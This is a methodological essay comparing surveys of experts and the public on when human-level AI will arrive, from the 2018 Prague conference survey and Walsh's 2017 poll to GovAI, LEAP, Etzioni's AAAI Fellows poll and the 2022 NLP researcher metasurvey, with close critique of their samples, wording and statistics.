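The survey also contained calibration questions, short-range forecasts that the team could later check against events to see whose judgement was any good. Not all of them had come due when the preprint appeared, so the team tried a shortcut it calls "naïve calibration". Nobody without inside information should be completely certain about the future, so it flagged everyone who had answered 0% or 100% to any of these questions. That was 41 people out of 157. (The preprint counts 157 completed surveys here and 164 elsewhere.)

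The team then added this as an eleventh trait in the regression. It had no detectable effect on median dates, but at the 99% stages one group gave ranges about 1.7 to 1.8 times as wide as the other's. The wider ranges presumably came from those who had avoided 0% and 100%, since people unwilling to claim certainty about next year should also be less certain about 2070. The Prague effect remained at all the harder stages, but its p-value at the easiest stage rose from 0.061 to 0.116.

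The team called the results of this test inconclusive, and the supporting numbers also have problems. The team claims in the preprint that the extra trait explains up to six percentage points more of the variation for a broad system doing 99% of tasks. But in the preprint's table, the figures before the trait is added are identical to four decimal places for the narrow and broad versions of that stage, so one pair is probably a copying error. Several other figures fall when the trait is added, which can't happen with an ordinary measure of explained variation on the same data, though it can with one that penalises extra variables.

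The shortcut is also rather crude, because someone who sensibly rounds a tiny probability to 0% gets the same flag as someone who is certain about everything.

### Who goes to a conference on human-level AI

The simplest explanation for the Prague dates is that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a similar bias affects the whole field, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into it, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialise in AGI.

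Who chooses to attend a conference can strongly affect the results of a survey held there. Suppose 30% of AI researchers expect machines to do 90% of tasks within 15 years and the other 70% expect it to take 30 years or more. If the first group is three times as likely to attend the Prague conference, it makes up 56% of the audience. The median forecast there is then 15 years or less, compared with at least 30 in the field as a whole, even though the attendees are no better informed than other researchers.

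Evidence outside this survey also points to such a gap. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares dated public predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, based on only 13 and 16 statements respectively. Earlier conference polls show a smaller gap in the same direction. In AI Impacts' list, 72 people polled around the 2012 conference on AGI had a median year of 2040, against 2050 for 26 members of the Greek association for AI. The conference on AGI is one of the meetings that merged to form the 2018 Prague event.

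Still, AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, since they work on the problem in question, unlike, say, a specialist in speech recognition. They may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers how to use the distribution of answers to distinguish these explanations. If AGI researchers were too hopeful about their own projects, their estimates of the time remaining might all be shorter by the same fraction. Selection of optimists into the field would make their answers resemble those of the most optimistic AI researchers generally. Expertise might produce a narrower range of dates, or a gap at dates that nobody who knows the subject well would predict. In practice, these distributions all look much alike.

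The halved predicted waits in Prague look like the uniform shrinkage because of the method used. A regression on logarithms with a single term for the conference can only express the conference's effect as a proportional change, whatever the cause.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at the different conferences had similar expectations of automation up to 2028 and differed only on the more extreme stages, with Prague attendees expecting the last and hardest tasks to be automated far sooner. General optimism about technology alone therefore doesn't explain the Prague answers. The conference may have attracted people who already believed general AI was achievable before long, or its attendees may have had real knowledge about general AI.

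Comparing narrow with broad systems does not separate the two. If AGI specialists had special insight into building a single general machine, they should differ from everyone else mainly on the broad stages. At 90% of tasks the Prague effect is almost the same for narrow and broad systems, 49% and 50%. But a broad system also satisfies the narrow version, so someone who expects a general machine by 2033 has to give an early date for both.

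Selection could therefore account for the whole gap, but the survey doesn't show that it does. AI Impacts suggests treating the gap between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. The mainstream attendees aren't a neutral baseline either, since they also chose to work in AI.

### The organisers' own poll

GoodAI, a Prague company that works on AGI and hosted the conference there, also ran a second poll of attendees, online, with SingularityNET, an AI company led by Ben Goertzel. Marek Rosa, who runs GoodAI, wrote in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* (2018) that over 500 people attended. The programme had an extra track for a wider audience, so not all of them were researchers.

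Robitzski (2018), in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, reports that 37% of those polled expected human-level AI within 10 years, 28% thought it would take 20, and 2% said it would never exist. The remaining third of the answers are unexplained. Assuming that the 28% meant between 10 and 20 years, the median is about 15 years, the same as the Prague figure in the Auburn survey for 90% of human tasks. The two polls asked different questions of overlapping groups, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

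The details are less certain. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) reports that nearly 40% chose "five to ten years", which isn't the same as "within 10 years" if some people picked an earlier option. When the poll was halfway through, Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, gave a figure of more than 40% in an interview with a university news site (Velinger, 2018, *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*). Neither Robitzski nor Future Timeline gives the number of people who answered.

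Future Timeline's headline attributes the five-to-ten-year date to "experts", although about six in ten respondents chose a different answer. Goertzel said the results showed that an increasing number of experts expected AGI sooner than people commonly think, but a single poll can't show an increase.

The speakers Robitzski interviewed were more divided than one would expect from the percentages. Goertzel thought human-level AI was less than ten years off. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, saw no sign that anyone was near it and wasn't sure it would ever come. In a light-hearted round of guesses on the last day, Tomas Mikolov of Facebook said 50 years, Kenneth Stanley of Uber said "between 20 and 2,000 years", and Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

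The optimists also disagreed about how to reach AGI. Goertzel believed that the core algorithms already existed and that researchers needed to connect them in new ways. Afanasjeva told Velinger that AI's successes at the time depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, unlike human learning, and that AGI still needed good ideas. But she thought AGI might not be far away, because someone might come up with the right algorithm.

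AI Impacts' list has no other poll of conference attendees from 2018 or 2019. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) describes the company's poll as practice for a worldwide survey of what the public thinks about AGI.

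## Putting one question to experts and the public

In early 2017, Toby Walsh asked experts and members of the public when human-level AI would arrive. The public expected it more than twenty years sooner than the experts did. In *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, Walsh describes the experts as more cautious and suggests that the public should expect slower progress.

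Walsh took the question from two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who in 2012 and 2013 had polled 170 people working in AI. The question was when a computer would match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. Respondents picked one year for a 10% chance, one for 50% and one for 90%. The options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

Three groups answered between 20 January and 5 February. The AI experts had published at AAAI's 2015 conference or at IJCAI in 2011. The robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference in 2016 or were fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. The members of the public had just read an article on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, about a poker program.

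| Group | People | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

None of the median years for Walsh's three groups was among the dates he offered. He calculated the share of each group that chose each date or an earlier one, then interpolated between the two dates on either side of 50%. The AI authors' median of 2061 means that fewer than half chose 2050 or earlier and more than half chose 2075 or earlier, so the middle author chose 2075. The middle reader chose 2040. The gap between authors and readers is therefore 35 years in the dates they chose and 22 years after interpolation.

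The experts' years for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are much less precise than they look. Both are later than the last date on the list, so they depend on the year Walsh used for "after 2100", which he doesn't give. The answers show only that the middle expert in each group ticked "after 2100".

### Which jobs would go

Walsh asked about jobs before he asked about dates. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. Their machine-learning model was trained on 70 occupations that a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had labelled by hand as at risk or not. Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to his three groups, ten at a time, and asked which were at risk in the next two decades, or by about 2037.

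On average, the robotics experts picked 29.0 occupations, the AI authors 31.1 and the readers 36.5. The difference between the two expert groups was not statistically significant, but the readers clearly differed from both. The readers' median was 37, the same number of occupations that the Oxford group had labelled as at risk.

Answers varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped heavily. The standard deviation was about 11 occupations, roughly twice the gap between readers and AI authors. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, a random reader would have picked more occupations than a random AI author only about 64% of the time.

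The four occupations on which experts and readers differed most were all white-collar jobs.

| Occupation | Experts who said it was at risk | Readers who said it was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |

Lawyers, law clerks, physicians, surgeons and people in marketing came next, with gaps of around 20 points. The readers expected machines to take on much more professional work than the experts expected.

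Walsh sided with the experts on all four occupations in the table. He thought technical writers had little to fear, because computers were still far from writing long, detailed documents. Language models can now draft such documents, so the readers' answer looks better today than it did in 2017. But drafting is only part of the job, and the two decades the survey asked about aren't over.

Respondents who gave a later date for human-level AI also tended to put fewer occupations at risk. Walsh says the experts' later dates can explain their caution about jobs. This pattern shows that people's answers were consistent with each other, but it doesn't explain why the experts gave later dates.

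### Did knowledge make the experts cautious?

Walsh recruited his experts and readers in such different ways that the experts may have given later dates for reasons other than knowing more about AI. If their knowledge does explain the difference, the public would do well to follow them.

The readers reached the survey through an article by Walsh, which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also published on its blog. It appeared shortly before Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, finished beating four of the world's top poker players. Walsh listed other games that people had lost to machines, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016, and said examples of AI taking over in narrow fields were growing "almost weekly". He asked whether computers would eventually take all the jobs, quoted the Oxford figure of 47%, and invited readers to fill in the survey. In return, they could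 choose a charity to receive a donation.

Anyone who answered had therefore chosen to read about AI and had just seen a list of its victories. The article also pointed out some limitations of the Oxford study, but it could easily have made early dates seem more plausible. Walsh doesn't mention showing the experts anything similar.

His lists of experts may have pushed their dates the other way. The people on the IJCAI list had published there in 2011, before deep learning took over the field, and neither conference list included anyone who started in AI after 2015. In the preprint of the same paper, Walsh (2017) says he sent questionnaires to the robotics group until he had at least 100 replies. He doesn't say how many people he invited in either expert group, so readers can't calculate a response rate or check whether the respondents were typical.

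He also collected personal details only from the readers. Of these, 85% had a degree, 59% were under 44 and 40% earned at least $100,000 a year. Without the same details for the experts, analysts can't compare experts with readers of the same age or education. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* notes that the job results cover only 473 of the 548 readers, with no explanation.

The last row of the first table does not fit well with the idea that people who know more about AI are more cautious. The readers' median of 2039 is almost the same as the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom got from people working in AI. Walsh attributes this to the make-up of Müller and Bostrom's sample. The largest group was 72 people from a conference on AGI, where 64% of delegates completed the survey, compared with 31% of everyone Müller and Bostrom approached. Only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited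 AI authors. As Walsh had predicted, experts outside AGI were more cautious than this sample.

AGI specialists are no less informed than other AI researchers about how to build a general machine. If their predictions agree with the public's and differ from those of other researchers, expertise alone doesn't determine the dates people predict. Evidence from within the field also gives little support to the idea that more knowledgeable researchers simply predict later dates. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the researchers GovAI surveyed in 2019, those with more citations did not give reliably later or earlier dates than the rest.

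### The American public in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public for GovAI in 2018. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population in gender, age, race and education. If Walsh's readers gave early dates mainly because AI enthusiasts clicked on his article, a sample of the general public should have given later ones.

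The public gave earlier dates than the experts. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent puts the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also pooled the answers with the method that AI Impacts used for its 2016 survey, and got a median year of 2026. It is now 2026, and machines still can't do most paid manual work. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it also gave a 50% chance of a later date.

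The 54% comes from an odd source. People could choose one of seven ranges, such as "40–60% chance", and Zhang and Dafoe used the middle of each range, so someone who picked that one counted as 50%. About 13% answered "I don't know". According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the team replaced such answers with the average of everyone else's, which was 54%. The answers in GovAI's *Appendix B* show what happened next:

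- about 48% of the sample chose one of the four ranges up to 60%
- the next 13% were the people who didn't know, now counted as 54%
- the remaining 39% chose a range above 60%

The public's median of 54% for 2028 falls among people who didn't know and gave no forecast. Leaving them out lowers it to 50%. The figures for 2038 and 2068 hardly change, and the public's dates remain very early.

### How close the two definitions are

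A year later, GovAI asked researchers about human-level machine intelligence and got a median year of 2060, 34 years after the public's 2026. Whether the two dates can be compared depends on the wording of the questions. The public's version describes machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The researchers' version also uses the phrase "almost all", but defines it as more than 90% of tasks and requires machines to outperform the median human *paid to do that task*.

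Those last words make the definition much harder to meet. The median adult can't translate Japanese or install a boiler, so a machine that did both badly could beat the median adult and still lose to a typical translator or heating engineer. Read literally, the public's definition is easier to meet, so it should be met sooner. But the public may not have read it literally, and many people probably pictured a machine as capable as a person.

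The researchers' version also ties the tasks to O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. The public's version has no such list, but gives the example of common-sense questions a travel agent might ask. The two definitions are similar enough for a rough comparison, but the 34-year gap can't be entirely due to a difference in opinion.

Still, the difference in definitions probably doesn't account for most of the gap. GovAI asked researchers about a much easier event than AI Impacts had in 2016, yet their median year barely changed, although changing expectations may have hidden some of the effect. The question format doesn't explain the gap either. The public answered only in the fixed-years format, which tends to produce later dates, so the public's date might have been even earlier with the mixture of formats used for researchers.

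Zhang and Dafoe give a different reason for thinking the definition doesn't matter much. They say a pilot survey in July 2017 used the definition shown to researchers in 2016 and found similar results. But the pilot wording they quote defines human-level AI as systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which can complete tasks as successfully as the average person. It doesn't mention doing every task, or cost, so it isn't the definition the researchers saw.

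The pilot suggests that the public pays little attention to the details of the definition. Its respondents, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, put the chance of human-level AI at 44% by 2027. The 2018 sample gave a higher chance for 2028, even though its definition required machines to beat the median person at almost every task. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough.

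In a January 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Zhang accepted that the researchers' higher bar might have caused some of the gap. She still thought the gap was large and hoped the next survey of researchers would make the results easier to compare.

In the 2018 sample, the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave medians of 50% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 73% by 2068. Their median for 2038 was the same as everyone else's, but they were more doubtful about the long run. Technical education may make people a little more cautious, but these graduates' answers were still much closer to those of the rest of the public than to those of AI researchers.

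Enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain why the public expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than AI researchers did. In the same survey, 34% of the public expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, while just over a quarter expected it to be good. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected more benefit than harm.

### Public polls since 2023

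More recent polls of the public alone still find early dates. Public First, a polling company, found that 55% of Americans thought AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year before. If everyone had a particular year in mind, the median was 2039 or earlier, which matches Walsh's readers. Public First also reports that people expected AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans by the end of the 2040s.

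The Sentience Institute, a US research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, has asked Americans when they expect AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. Its discussion of the results, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, considers how policy might change if people expect any of these within five years. It contrasts the public's short timelines with those of forecasters on the website Metaculus, who in December 2023 expected AGI in August 2032.

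These polls ask about "human-level" intelligence or AGI, which people may take to mean little more than a chatbot that seems as clever as they are. The end of the 2030s isn't an especially early forecast for that.

### When the public gives the later date

On one recent question, the public instead expected a later date than experts did. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

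Getting to eight hours from the hour and a half that the best system managed when the survey opened takes about 2.4 doublings. Reaching eight hours in the middle of each group's year would take:

- one doubling every 11 months for the superforecasters
- one every 21 months for the experts
- one every four and a half years or so for the public

The superforecasters' answer implies the fastest progress, but even that isn't very fast. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. Someone who held both median views would have to expect progress to slow sharply after 2026.

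The public may have reached its date by extrapolating in a straight line. Someone who thinks that AI took three years to reach an hour and a half, and will go on adding half an hour a year, would expect eight hours in 2039, close to the public's answer. Many people unfamiliar with the benchmark may think this way, but the survey doesn't show how respondents chose their dates.

A third study found almost no gap. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026, in a project by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the best match, in the judgement of a panel of experts:

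- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives the average probabilities.

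| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public gave the rapid scenario four points more than the economists did, but also gave the slow one two points more. The public gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 59%, and the economists gave them 61%. The AI specialists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, also rated the rapid scenario least likely. The middle half of them gave it between 5% and 20%, compared with 5% to 25% for the public.

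Opinions differed far more within each group than between the two averages. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between about 17% and 60%, and the public's answers ranged almost as widely.

The choice of scenarios may have hidden some disagreement. The slow scenario already assumes considerable progress, so people who expect AI to stall have to choose it along with people who expect steady improvement. Respondents were also predicting what experts would say about AI in 2030, and those who expect a cautious panel might give lower probabilities than they would if asked about AI itself.

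Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, about 3%, compared with 29% of the public and 70% of the superforecasters. Experts could earn $100 an hour for up to ten hours, while members of the public got a flat $30, later raised to $40. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' responses by experience and region to match the economists they had invited, but they didn't weight the other groups. They warn that the results for those groups describe only the people who took part, not the wider populations.

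### Why the order changes

The event being forecast probably matters most. "Human-level AI" is easy to picture, and someone who has never heard of METR can give a date for it based on general impressions of AI, films and the news. Most people are unfamiliar with the idea of an eight-hour software task, and a good forecast depends on knowing how quickly the measured length of tasks AI can complete has been growing. Experts and superforecasters are more likely to know that, so they should give earlier dates when the trend is fast.

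Concrete questions don't always make the public's forecasts later, though. Walsh's readers also expected more automation than experts did in particular jobs, such as economist and civil engineer. People can easily imagine a computer doing a familiar job, and they may overlook the parts that are hard to automate. Experts may know more about those parts, or may have been too sceptical in 2017.

How experts and the public are recruited could also change which group expects faster progress. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population, and they may think harder about a forecast than people who answer a poll quickly. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI researchers, whereas Walsh surveyed only published AI and robotics researchers and IEEE fellows. Replacing Walsh's published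 AI researchers with Müller and Bostrom's respondents would have removed the gap he found between their forecasts and the public's for a 50% chance.

Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the early dates the public gave in 2017 and 2018. YouGov's representative sample gave a median year thirteen years earlier than Walsh's self-selected readers did. The questions differed, but if interest in AI were the main reason for early dates, Walsh's readers should have given the earlier median.

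Expert opinion has also moved since Walsh's survey. AI Impacts' median year for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in its 2016 survey to 2042 in its latest. The public's answers to Public First hardly changed between two successive years. If the public has stayed near the end of the 2030s while researchers' forecasts have moved nearly twenty years earlier, most of the 22-year gap Walsh found may have closed. Researchers might even give an earlier date than the public if they answered Public First's question, because "a human level of intelligence" is much easier to reach than doing every task more cheaply than a person.

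## Two earlier polls with fixed answers: AAAI Fellows in 2016 and language researchers in 2022

Most of the dates so far come from people who gave probabilities for particular years. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked senior researchers a single question in 2016 and published only how many gave each of four answers. In 2022 a group of language researchers asked their colleagues to agree or disagree with a list of statements. The share of people who choose an answer in such polls can differ a lot from the probability they would assign to it.

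Suppose ten researchers each see a 40% chance that some event will happen within 25 years. A survey that asks for probabilities gets an average of 40%, but a poll that asks when it will happen probably gets ten answers of "more than 25 years", because each researcher thinks that more likely than not. If instead four are certain it will happen within 25 years and six are certain it won't, the average probability is still 40%, but four of the ten answer "within 25 years". The share who give that answer is sure to match the average probability only if everyone is certain.

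### Eighty Fellows and one question

AAAI Fellows are people who have contributed to AI over a long period, usually at least ten years. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of them on Etzioni's behalf, and 80 (41%) replied. The only question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was when "we will achieve Superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined this as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

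| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

AI Impacts says the Fellows may have typed in numbers that Etzioni then grouped. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who took part, describes his own answer as "more than 25 years", so he probably chose from fixed answers.

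The best-known AI systems at the time played games. In the month of the poll, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* five years earlier. Neither system could play the other's game. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017.

The poll doesn't give a median year. When the 80 answers are ordered from earliest to latest, with "never" at the end, the 40th and 41st are both "more than 25 years", so the median is some time after March 2041. It can't be narrowed further, because the 54 people who gave that answer could all have been thinking of 2045, which would make the median 2045, or of 2300, which would make it 2300.

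Fellows may also differ in what they mean by "thinking" that superintelligence will come in a given year. One may give the year by which it becomes more likely than not, and another the year by which they would be nearly sure. This made it hard for Walsh to compare the poll with the one in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but he judged the results similar if Etzioni's question meant the year by which the chance reaches 90%. Müller and Bostrom's median for that probability was 2075, 59 years after Etzioni's poll.

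The poll can't show when Fellows expected AGI either, because its question was about superintelligence, a much higher standard than matching people. A Fellow who expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen "more than 25 years", as would one who expected neither before 2200.

### Does a distant date mean no threat?

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He was objecting to alarming news coverage of AI and to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he criticised for relying on surveys of researchers for its dates. According to the article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity. Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Of the 80 Fellows, 74 had answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never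 be achieved.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later surveyed the American public for GovAI, replied in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they point out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was worried anyway. They argue that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

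Etzioni's conclusion doesn't follow from the 80 answers. All 54 people who said "more than 25 years" could have been worried about superintelligence, or none of them. Even the 20 who said "never" might have feared what weaker systems could do. The answers support a narrower claim, that very few Fellows expected superintelligence by 2041, which is a fair reply to anyone who believed researchers thought it was imminent. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being imminent, and Dafoe and Russell quote a passage from his book that says so.

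Dafoe and Russell are right about the logic, but some of their evidence is thin. Russell is one Fellow, and his worry doesn't show how many of the other 53 felt the same. They took their numbers from Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 people on that list replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

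Dafoe and Russell also claimed that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with Müller and Bostrom's. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that a fuller analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the two sets of results similar. They may well be, but the answer "more than 25 years" covers every date after 2041, so it would be consistent with almost any forecast.

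Dafoe and Russell say that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. This step in the comparison is shaky because the median answer was 2040, which was 27 or 28 years away when the respondents answered but only 24 years away in 2016. The comparison still works, because superintelligence should take longer than human-level AI.

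The two also suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That reads too much into the answers as well. The four options did not include "don't know", so a Fellow who seriously doubted that superintelligence would ever come could still have chosen "more than 25 years".

AI Impacts ran a better test in the same year with a survey that asked machine learning researchers about both dates and danger. Their median year for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, 45 years away. AI Impacts reports that two thirds of the researchers still said the risk problem Russell describes was at least moderately important. According to a discussion of the survey on the blog Slate Star Codex, earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and rating its risks as high.

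These answers support Dafoe and Russell's main point, that people can expect advanced AI to be decades away and still take its dangers seriously. They also give Etzioni some support, because the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at only one in twenty, though a reader could consider that risk either small or alarming.

In his November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and repeated that claims about the risk of AI need data. He did not defend the inference that a distant date means there is no threat. Inverse, an online magazine, quotes him as saying that it is reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years or more. He and his critics therefore seem to have disagreed less about dates than about whether such a distant danger deserves attention now.

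He later listed signs that would mean AGI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. Sceptics could use such a list to find out that they were wrong, but they can't check an answer of "more than 25 years" until 2041.

### What language researchers thought in 2022

The second poll asked about methods and gave no dates. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, when the most prominent language models included OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. ChatGPT came out that November.

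The team aimed to survey people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. It counted 6,323 such people, and 327 (5%) took part. It advertised the survey on Twitter, by email and at a conference, so the respondents were largely self-selected. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8%, compared with 26% of members. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities.

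Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement, with no neutral option. They were instructed to choose a side even if they leaned only slightly towards it. Anyone who couldn't judge could opt out in one of three ways, and the percentages exclude those people.

The team called the project a metasurvey because it also asked respondents to guess their peers' views. For each statement, respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, for the share of the 6,000 or so researchers who would agree or weakly agree. The team averaged the guesses, using the midpoint of each band.

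| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
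| Some important problems will need strong assumptions that experts build in | 51% | 37% |

### Why few agreed about scaling

The scaling statement claimed that, given all the computing power and data that could exist this century, existing techniques would be sufficient to solve every important real-world problem in the field. A researcher who thought scaling would solve 95% of them would have to disagree. The extreme wording was partly deliberate. In the forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organisers says people who tested early drafts pushed the team towards statements that seemed controversial.

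The statement was about language problems, whereas AAAI's 2025 survey asked about AGI. The 2022 survey mentioned AGI only in other statements, and the team deliberately left the term undefined, asking people to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt. The organiser also says in the post that the survey "didn't target AGI timelines".

The 17% and 57% results are consistent. Since 57% saw large models as significant steps toward AGI and only 17% accepted the scaling statement, at least 40% must have agreed with the first and not the second. These researchers thought that large models were progress but that something else would be needed, at least for some language problems. The 40% figure is rough because the people who opted out differ from statement to statement.

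Respondents who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to see progress toward AGI and to believe in scaling, but the correlations were weak to moderate (0.42 and 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match). The strongest dividing line the team found between respondents was their attitude to scaling, and it accounted for under 12% of the variation in their answers, so sorting the field into believers and sceptics would misdescribe many researchers.

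### How the field misjudged itself

Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, when only about one in six did. That 30-point gap was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what most researchers thought. The visibility of companies' work may also have led respondents to overestimate support for scaling. Companies build the largest models, and more than four in five respondents expected them to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years.

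Another possible explanation for part of the gap is that people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle. The average guess about scaling was 47%, close to the 50% that would result if guesses were spread evenly across the five bands, and the guesses did vary widely. The same tendency would make people underestimate popular views, and they did. For instance, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmarks, but the average guess was 65%.

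The near-perfect guesses about AGI are weak evidence that researchers knew the subject was controversial, though Michael and colleagues interpret them that way and may be right. The real shares were 57% and 58%, so someone who knew nothing and answered "40–60%" every time would have come within eight points.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence that researchers misjudged one another. About half of the respondents thought that some problems would need linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would need built-in expert assumptions. Guesses that drifted towards 50% would have been almost exactly right, but the average guesses were 38% and 37%. Respondents underestimated their colleagues' support for the main alternatives to pure scaling and overestimated support for scaling itself.

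The sample could also have contributed to the gap. Respondents were guessing about all 6,323 researchers, and the team compared those guesses with the opinions of the 327 who replied. In the published paper, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of people from industry may matter for the scaling question, since industry is closely associated with scaling. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. For 47% of the full group to agree, about 49% of those who didn't reply would have had to agree, nearly three times the share among those who did.

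The overrepresentation of Americans probably had the opposite effect. In the survey, 61% of people in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling. With fewer Americans and more Europeans in the sample, support for the scaling statement might have been even lower. The survey had too few respondents in Asia to show how including more of them would have changed the results.

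More confident respondents were not better at guessing the field's opinions. The 5% who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 21 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident were the most accurate, off by 18.5 points. A researcher who sincerely tells a journalist that "most people in the field" believe in scaling may therefore be quite wrong.

In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to use gaps like these to find the right answer, which is to pick the one that is more popular than people predicted. They reasoned that a well-informed minority knows the right answer and also knows that most people will get it wrong. Here the rule favors the answer that scaling won't be enough, which 83% chose and only 53% were expected to choose. The rule works well for factual questions, but its record on forecasts is mixed, and Michael and colleagues don't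 treat the result as evidence that the majority was right.

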